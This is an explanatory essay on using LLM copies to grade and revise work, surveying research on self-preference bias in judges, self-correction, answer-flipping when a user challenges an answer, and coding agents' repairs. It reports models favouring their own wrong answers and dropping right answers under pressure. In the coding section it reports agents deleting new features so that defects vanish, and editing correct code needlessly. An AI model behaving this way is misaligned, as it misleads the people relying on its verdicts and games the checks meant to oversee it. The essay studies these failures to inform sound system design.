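Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer in the main experiment raised the share of planted errors found by at least one reviewer from 56.7% to 58.0%.

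## Asking a copy for a grade

A review lists faults, but an orchestrator often needs only a grade that shows which of two drafts is better or whether a draft is good enough to use. Many researchers suspect that models show self-preference, which means they grade their own text more generously than its quality warrants. An orchestrator that grades the work of its copies is always grading the kind of text it would have written, so the size and cause of this bias matter.

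### Votes, scores and rubrics

When a model judges which of two answers is better, their order often affects its vote, so researchers usually ask twice, swapping the order the second time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts two contradictory votes as a tie. Researchers who can see the judge's probabilities can also record how likely it was to name each answer, so that a 95% vote counts for more than a 55% vote.

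Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs when there are many candidates, because ten answers need ten scores but make 45 pairs. But judges use a scale differently, and some use only a small part of it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of story ideas from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings for every criterion on two neighbouring numbers. Scores this close together leave an orchestrator little room to set a threshold.

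A rubric divides the grade into criteria and describes what a low or high score on each means. In the story experiment, a 1 for coherence meant the ideas contained contradictions no single story could resolve, and a 7 meant they fitted together without logical tension. A judge can use a rubric with either scores or votes.

### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew wide attention to self-preference. It studied news summaries and used models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4. The models favoured their own summaries, and the preference was stronger in models that were better at telling their own text from other text (self-recognition). This suggests that a judge favours its own work because it recognises it.

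Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply favour text they find probable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the judge would have given token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means the judge could have predicted every token, and a perplexity of 10 means it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model chose probable tokens when writing it.

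The two explanations have different implications for an orchestrator comparing answers from several copies. If judges favour text because their own model wrote it, they should treat all the copies alike, but if they favour familiar text, they may also prefer the most typical answer to a better but more unusual one.

### When a model deserves its own vote

Both explanations assume that a bias exists. A high rate of votes for its own answers doesn't prove that a model is biased, because a model that writes better answers than its rival should vote for its own more often.

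Chen, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by using tasks with known answers: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Eleven open models from 2024 compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right, and asked two questions about them:

- When the judge voted for itself, how often was its answer the right one? For the largest Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, the share was 96.6%.
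- When the judge's own answer was wrong, how often did it vote for itself anyway? For the same model on mathematics, the share was 86%.

These figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong, so nearly all its votes for itself were deserved. When it was wrong, it usually still voted for its own answer over a better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues call these undeserved votes harmful self-preference, and found them more common in stronger models on mathematics and knowledge questions. The 86% implies a catch rate of at most 14% for the model's own errors, even when it had a right answer to compare them with.

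### When the judge is guessing

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge can vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it votes at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, but it would choose anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

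They begin by splitting the bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is actually better, *m* is the judge's average vote for itself on those questions, and *u* is its average vote for itself on the rest.

Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with those of a reference model. Its own answer is better on 70 questions, and on those it votes for itself with an average probability of 90%. On the other 30, it votes for itself with an average probability of 50%. The unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 points and the unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 points, so the bias is 15 − 7 = 8 points. The direct calculation gives the same result, since the judge gives itself 78% of the vote and its answers are better on 70% of the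 questions.

The total bias can be close to zero even if the judge is too lenient towards its own worse answers. If it voted for its 70 better answers with a probability of only 79%, the two parts would almost cancel, but it would be just as lenient towards its 30 worse answers.

To find out how much of that leniency depends on authorship, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's worse answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference answer. The judge then votes again:

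$$\text{surplus} = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference. If the judge in the example gives the other model's 30 worse answers an average of 45%, the surplus is 5 points. Only those 5 points can count as self-preference. The other 45 come from the judge's weakness on these questions, so 90% of the apparent self-preference disappears.

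### What remained after the comparison

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models and nine datasets. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of their results. Its middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
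| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, programming | 25.8% | 18.9% | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that stay statistically significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference. According to the introduction, 89.6% of measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction. They list the percentage by which self-preference fell for each of 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The average fall is 89.55% over the 50 combinations that exclude news summaries and 93.5% over all 54, so roughly one-tenth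 of the measured effect remains.

Judges vary widely around that average. In 21 of the 54 combinations the surplus was zero or negative, which counts as a fall of 100% or more and pulls the average up. In the 28 combinations where a statistically significant surplus remained, the average fall was about 75%. Self-preference is therefore nearly absent in many judges and substantial in some, particularly the larger ones.

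The news summaries came from the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. Both GPT judges voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for their own. This removes much of the support for the original finding, but it doesn't show that the judges were biased against themselves. "Worse" means only that GPT-5 preferred the reference summary, and the summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, so they may have lost by a smaller margin.

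In a stricter version of the test, the replacement had to give the same wrong answer as the judge, so any remaining surplus had to come from how the answer was written or argued. On average across the mathematics, programming and knowledge questions, eight of the eleven judges showed no surplus, but Llama-3.3-70B still gave its own version 13 points more and Qwen2.5-32B gave its own 12 points more. Either recognition or familiarity could explain the remaining surplus.

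The comparison also resolves a disagreement about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the judge's win rate by its own votes minus its win rate by the votes of a panel of three other models. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had a bias of 2.1. They concluded that larger models are less biased, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had found more harmful self-preference in larger models.

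A judge that voted at random would produce nearly the same result as the smallest model. It would give itself about half the votes, and if the panel thought it deserved 8%, its bias would be 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from *Beyond the Surface* and found that the same small model voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time. Small models have a large total bias because they lose often and guess. Large models rarely lose, but when they do, they still vote for their own wrong answers.

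The reason the judge voted for a wrong answer matters little to an orchestrator. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no surplus on knowledge questions, yet it still gave wrong answers about 35% of the vote. Ignoring who wrote an answer would not have made it a better checker.

### Models that favour other models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured the bias on pairs of answers of about equal quality, so that neither answer clearly deserved to win. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each model then chose between its own answer and one with a similar score, with each pair shown in both orders.

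The bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. To get the baseline, the researchers gave the model pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the model chose it both times.

Eight models favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a copy will grade too generously.

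Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects only for a judge's indecision, although they present it as a correction for general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. By their definition, every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge kept its choice when the order changed. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself, even if it paid no attention to authorship.

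### What an author label does

To remove writing style from the comparison, Chae and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2026, a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas and asked each model to choose the 20 that would work best together. Each model did this 30 times, and the same models then scored all 300 selections blind. Every selection used sentences from the same list, so no model could recognise its own wording. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

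Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage for a judge's own work was 0.003 points.

That figure leaves out the two judges whose scores barely varied. With all ten included, the advantage was 0.18 points and statistically significant, but it was no longer significant in a statistical model that let the bias differ between judges. The bias varied widely between judges in that model, so an average near zero could come from some judges favouring themselves and others doing the opposite.

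In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally. The prompt labeled each selection as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score with a "self" label | Average score with an "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

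The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "self" than to work labelled "other". Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges raised the score for "self" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised it only for "self", GPT-5.5 lowered it only for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered it for both.

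A smaller test on research proposals suggests that the effect extends beyond stories. "Self" labels raised the overall grade by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the grade for novelty by slightly more, but lowered the grade for feasibility by about 0.1.

Khullar and colleagues found only a small effect when they labelled insecure code, typically no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The effect here is similar in size, at 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. A shift of that size rarely matters for work that is clearly good or bad, but it can decide a borderline case.

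Chae and colleagues take their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the judges did not favour their own selections in the unlabelled test, even though those selections followed the judges' usual pattern. This evidence is weak, because Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns the probability of the wording, and here people had fixed the wording in advance. The label experiment shows that a belief about authorship can affect a grade, but not that judges form such a belief when they read unlabelled text.

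### Comparing the remedies

Removing author labels is the easiest remedy, because an orchestrator can do it by editing a prompt. Phrases such as "your earlier draft" or "the answer from the other agent" give the judge information it doesn't need for grading. Chae and colleagues did not test removing labels in a working system, but when answers were unlabelled, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no self-preference on average.

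Rewriting all the answers in one style removes clues to authorship beyond the labels. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style before the judge saw them. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The result doesn't show whether the judge was recognising its own writing or favouring familiar text, because rewriting makes the text both harder to recognise and less typical of the judge. Rewriting is also risky before checking for errors, because the rewriting model may fix or introduce them. It is rarely suitable for code, where the exact text matters.

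Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. In four models with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but the reduction varied between models and was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. The judges remained about as good as before at telling clearly better answers from clearly worse ones. The method needs only a new prompt, though the judge has to write more.

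The evidence on reasoning is harder to interpret. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict, judges that first reasoned step by step, and models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. On mathematics and knowledge questions, judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and the long-reasoning models did so least often. The reduction was smaller on the knowledge questions. The long-reasoning models had different weights from the other judges, so their lower rate could come from longer reasoning, further training or both.

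Roytburg and colleagues tested the claim and found only limited support, but their detailed results are more favourable to reasoning than that conclusion suggests. With a step-by-step prompt, judges voted for their own wrong answers more often in 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The paper measures self-preference as how much more often judges vote for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, and this difference was lower in 11 of the 15. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning covered very different numbers of questions. Reasoning may have reduced favouritism without making the judges any better at rejecting wrong answers.

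Their test also used only ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt, so it doesn't contradict the result for models trained to reason at length. But two other studies give reason for caution. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes slightly increased the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B had a bias of 2.6 points, while one reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had a bias of 4.8 and another had 0.6.

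Another approach is to use a judge that is better at the task, because it makes fewer mistakes to be lenient about. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models which solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. An orchestrator that already uses the best available model can't switch to a stronger judge, and the mistakes its model still makes are the ones it is most likely to mark as correct.

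### When every candidate comes from a copy

An orchestrator that chooses between two copies' answers has less to fear from self-preference than these experiments might suggest. *Beyond the Surface* describes a judge's score for an answer as roughly its quality *Q* plus a bias *b*. The probability that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big((Q_1 + b_1) - (Q_2 + b_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

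If copies of the judge wrote both answers and its bias depends only on authorship, the bias terms *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal and cancel. The judge may still choose the worse answer, but not because it favours one author.

The bias doesn't cancel out if it depends on something that differs between the copies. If judges favour probable text, the most conventional answer gets the largest advantage, which could be a problem when an orchestrator asks several copies for varied ideas and has another copy choose among them. Labels can also bias the comparison, for example when the orchestrator produced one of two candidates itself and the prompt describes only that one as the judge's own.

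Scores do not cancel in this way, because the judge compares each answer with a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 outputs are right, and the checker rejects 8 wrong ones and 8 right ones. Suppose the checker decides by score, and a bonus for familiar work lifts half of the rejected outputs in each group over the threshold.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accepted | Right among accepted | Gain, in points |
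|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 40% | 10% | 84 | 85.7% | +5.7 |
| With the bonus | 20% | 5% | 92 | 82.6% | +2.6 |

If the bonus is the same for every output, raising the threshold by that amount cancels it. The engineer therefore has to choose the threshold using scores the judge gave to its copies' work, in the same format and with the same labels. A threshold based on another model's work, or on human work, may be too low. It may also be too high, since nearly half of the models Yang and colleagues tested favoured other models' answers. Raising the threshold doesn't help if the judge inflates the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, as Khullar and colleagues found when the judge graded within the worker's own conversation.

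Self-preference does the most direct harm when some of the work comes from elsewhere. An orchestrator might compare a subagent's rewrite with a programmer's existing code, or a copy's answer with one from another company's model. The outside work gets no bonus to cancel out the copy's. With a bias of 0.4 in the formula, a copy's answer beats an equally good outside answer 60% of the time. The outside answer must be 0.4 better in quality to have an even chance.

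A copy acting as judge is likely to share the worker's mistakes, so asking it to choose between the worker's answer and a different model's can waste the advantage of consulting that model. When the largest Qwen2.5 model compared its own wrong answer to a math problem with a right one, it chose its own 86% of the time. An orchestrator that consults a second model therefore has reason not to let a copy of itself make the choice alone. It can have the second model judge too, and send the cases where the two disagree to a test or a person.

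## Asking a copy for a correction

When a low grade indicates a problem with the work, the orchestrator's obvious next step is to ask a copy to correct it. In self-correction without external feedback, the model revises an output without a test, tool, label or other outside source to identify what is wrong. To follow a single prompt such as "review this and fix any problems", the model has to find an error, decide whether to change anything, and produce a better version.

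### When corrections do more harm than good

Suppose the checker from the earlier examples, with a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, rewrites every output it would have rejected. It fixes half of the wrong outputs it rewrites, but breaks three-quarters of the right outputs it rewrites. If the worker got 80 of 100 outputs right, the checker rewrites 8 wrong outputs and fixes 4. It also rewrites 8 right outputs and breaks 6. The score falls from 80 to 78, although when the checker only accepted or rejected outputs, the same verdicts left 85.7% of the accepted outputs right.

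Let *r* be the repair rate, the share of wrong outputs that revision makes right, and *d* the break rate, the share of right outputs that revision makes wrong. With *b* for the share right at the start,

$$\text{change in score} = (1-b)\,r - b\,d.$$

In the example, *r* is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and *d* is 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%.

| Right before revision, of 100 | Repaired | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
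| 20 | 16 | 1.5 | 34.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.75 | 56.25 |
| 80 | 4 | 6 | 78 |
| 90 | 2 | 6.75 | 85.25 |

Revision helps only if the ratio of the repair rate to the break rate, *r*/*d*, is greater than *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the fraction of answers the worker initially gets right. With these rates, revision helps only if the worker is right less than 73% of the time. If the worker is right 95% of the time, the repair rate must be more than 19 times the break rate. The same revision prompt can therefore raise scores on a hard benchmark and lower them on routine work.

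### Why early self-correction seemed to work

Several 2023 papers reported large improvements from revision. In Self-Refine, a model criticised its own output and rewrote it, several times if necessary. In Reflexion, a model wrote a reflection on a failed attempt before trying again. RCI raised scores on common-sense questions by around 15 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to information that a model would not have in normal use. In RCI and in Reflexion's tests on factual questions, the researchers compared each answer with the known right answer and stopped revising once the two matched. Revision therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so *d* was zero and the score could not fall.

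Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision with and without this stopping rule, using models that are now obsolete. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 school mathematics problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions on common sense, while the other models answered a sample of 200 from each set.

| Model and task | First answer | Revised, known answers decide when to stop | Revised once, no help | Revised twice, no help |
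|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, mathematics | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0% | not tested | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Random guessing with the same stopping rule would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the reported 89.7%. The common-sense questions have five options each, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time.

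Without help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics problems, and its changes made more correct answers wrong than they fixed. The wording of the review request may explain part of this. The prompt for GPT-3.5 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. But Llama-2 did just as badly on common-sense questions with a prompt saying that the answer might be right or wrong. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics score fell by only half a percentage point, or one question in 200. The models also reviewed their answers in the same conversation that had produced them, where the blind spot may have made errors harder to correct.

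Huang and colleagues found two other kinds of unfair comparison. In one, the methods being compared generated different numbers of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on mathematics, while a single answer scored 76.7%. But a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Revision can also appear to help because the first prompt was weak. One Self-Refine test asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. The revision step pointed out the missing words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement clearly in the first prompt gave 81.8% without any revision, and revising those texts lowered the share to 75.1%. An orchestrator can make the same mistake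 by telling the reviewer about a requirement that it never gave the worker. The revision then looks like a successful correction, but a better task description would have taken less compute.

### Finding the error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Annotators marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions and agreed with each other almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle.

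Five models had to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, was right at most 24.7% of the time. With prompts that made them check each step in more detail, the models wrongly rejected more sound solutions.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix an error, the researchers gave it the error's true location. The model discarded that step and everything after it, sampled a different step, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

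| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of an error led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs as giving it a random location, which supports the claim that finding errors was the larger obstacle. The phrase "can correct them" still overstates the result, because PaLM 2 failed to repair more than half of the wrong answers on every task even when given the true location. Some right answers became wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly.

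Tyen and colleagues point out that the benefit of correction depends on the worker's starting score. At the rates for swapped objects, a worker right 50% of the time would improve to 68.6%, but one right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%, but this is a rough figure because the break rate comes from only 45 right answers.

A model may correct fewer of its errors when it is given its own guess at where the error is. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) asked three old models to fix their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with and without such a guess. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% without the guess and 15.5% with it, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29.1% without it and 12.8% with it. The abstract says the guesses hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's fixes rose from 5 to 8 of 30. Claude 3 Haiku also fixed more errors than it had flagged when asked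 for a verdict (10.1%), probably because it solved some problems afresh without noticing what had been wrong. These results are weak evidence about current models. They also cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the same prompts would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Changing an answer because someone questioned it

Even a model that can find and fix errors may change an answer just because a user challenges it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without giving evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

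Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But it had been right 88.4% of the time, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Changing wrong answers would have raised its accuracy by only 3.5 points if every new answer had been right. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

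Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. If an orchestrator tells a copy that it has probably made a mistake, just to get it to check more carefully, the copy is likely to change more of its correct answers too.

Newer models differ widely. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a test with 200 questions, each followed by "Are you sure?".

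| Model | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 67 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely moved, but 19 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the two scores alone would not show. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual answers, reports a similar imbalance. Challenges with no content turned right answers wrong, but neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrected wrong ones.

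### Conditions for success

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed this research up to May 2024. They required the first answer to be the best the model could give with the information available to the reviser, which rules out known answers and weak first prompts. Under that standard, they found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They did find success under narrower conditions:

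- the answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce, as in the lists of politicians that Dhuliawala and colleagues used;
- the answer is easy to verify as a whole, such as a sum that has to equal 24;
- a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the code, supplies the feedback;
- developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, often with more than 100,000 examples.

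Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback, and that producing that feedback was harder. They also asked researchers to compare revision with other methods, such as voting, that use the same amount of computation, and to measure the quality of the feedback separately from the final score.

More recent tests fit these conditions fairly well, although the overall results are better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. Taken together, the models scored higher on every benchmark after revising. The table shows some of the results, with repair and break rates calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

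| Model and task | First score | Revised score | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, satisfiability | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open questions | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |

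Revision turned almost no right answers into wrong ones on satisfiability problems, where a model can check its answer clause by clause. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score fell slightly even though it had many errors to fix. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

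Stav and colleagues found that a second pass often helps newer models. They didn't compare revision with a vote or with a longer first attempt, so their results don't show that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### Coding agents that repair, delete and tinker

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of correction in a realistic setting. Its agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, worked on 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in ten open-source projects. Wynter planted defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Many of the defects broke a project rule, for example by importing a web component into the data layer.

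In one condition, each agent had to review the pull request against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems on its own. In the other, a commercial checker called CodeAssure gave the agent the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished patch. It also warned the agent if a file from the pull request had disappeared. Each agent worked on every pull request five times in each condition, and a repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

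| Outcome | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects repaired, agent alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Defects repaired, located findings but no deletion warning | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| Defects repaired, located findings and deletion warning | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| New feature removed, agent alone | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Correct pull requests with needless code edits, agent alone | 64% | 100% | 80% |

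The deletion warning matters because agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable did this in 44 of its 125 runs alone. A test that checked only whether the defect was gone would have given Fable a score of 80% instead of 45%.

Most of the improvement came on rules that were not visible in the code. Without help, the agents repaired visible defects, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind, in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, but they succeeded on architecture rules in only 5 to 19 of 45. The findings therefore helped by identifying which rule applied as well as the place in the code. General advice from another AI reviewer, GitHub Copilot's default review, did not significantly change the repair rate for Haiku or Sonnet.

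Haiku also treated the checker's findings as a complete list. In one pull request, four calls to a function needed correcting, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, though it had fixed all four calls in every run without the findings.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that sells the checker. The company had configured the checker with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and the checker detected all 31 defects. A real team's rules would be less complete. The same team built the checker and the program that scored the repairs, and nobody independent audited the final code. The outcome of every run is public, but the code changes are available only on request. The results are good evidence that agents can use accurate findings that give a defect's location, but they are a poor guide to how much this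 product would help elsewhere.

The agents also couldn't compile code or run tests, as coding agents normally can, which probably lowered the repair rates in both conditions. Fifty of the repairs that the scoring program accepted did not compile, all in Rust or C++, and an agent with a compiler might have fixed many of them. A compiler could also have revealed a few of the planted defects to an agent working alone, which would narrow the gap, but it would not have revealed most of the broken project rules. The study also doesn't directly test copies correcting copies, because the defects were planted.

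### Needless edits to correct work

Without the checker, every Sonnet run on the five correct pull requests edited the code. Fable edited it in 20 of 25 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. With the checker, none of the 75 runs changed any code. This doesn't prove that the checker stopped agents from editing correct code, because the instructions also differed. Agents with the checker were told to fix the reported findings, and there were none, while agents without it were asked to review the change and fix its problems.

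If Sonnet behaved the same way on 100 changes, 90 of them correct, it would repair about five and needlessly edit the 90 correct ones. Wynter did not test whether the needless edits broke anything, but someone would still have to review them.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found the same tendency with a different request. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were no longer in the code, so the right response was to change nothing. Even the best models made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then sometimes made no change when a bug was only partly fixed. Making a reviser more reluctant to change things can therefore lower both its break rate and its repair rate.

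Agents seem more restrained when a task requires changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and found that on average 11% of the units of code in a patch were unneeded. On one of its two benchmarks, the agents did about as well as human developers. Much of the risk may therefore come from asking for a correction when none is needed.

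An orchestrator can reduce that risk by first asking for a verdict, with "no change needed" as an acceptable answer, and requesting a revision only if the checker identifies a specific fault. The orchestrator can also keep the original unless there is evidence that the revision is better. In the example at the start of this section, revision repaired four outputs and broke six. If the orchestrator discarded three of the six harmful revisions and kept all four repairs, the score would rise from 80 to 81 instead of falling to 78.

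## Giving the checker evidence from tests and tools

Even a checker that has to name a specific fault may miss an error if it only reads the work, because it is a copy of the worker and may share the mistaken belief that caused the error. Running code, recomputing a figure or opening a source can expose the error, because the result does not depend on what the model believes.

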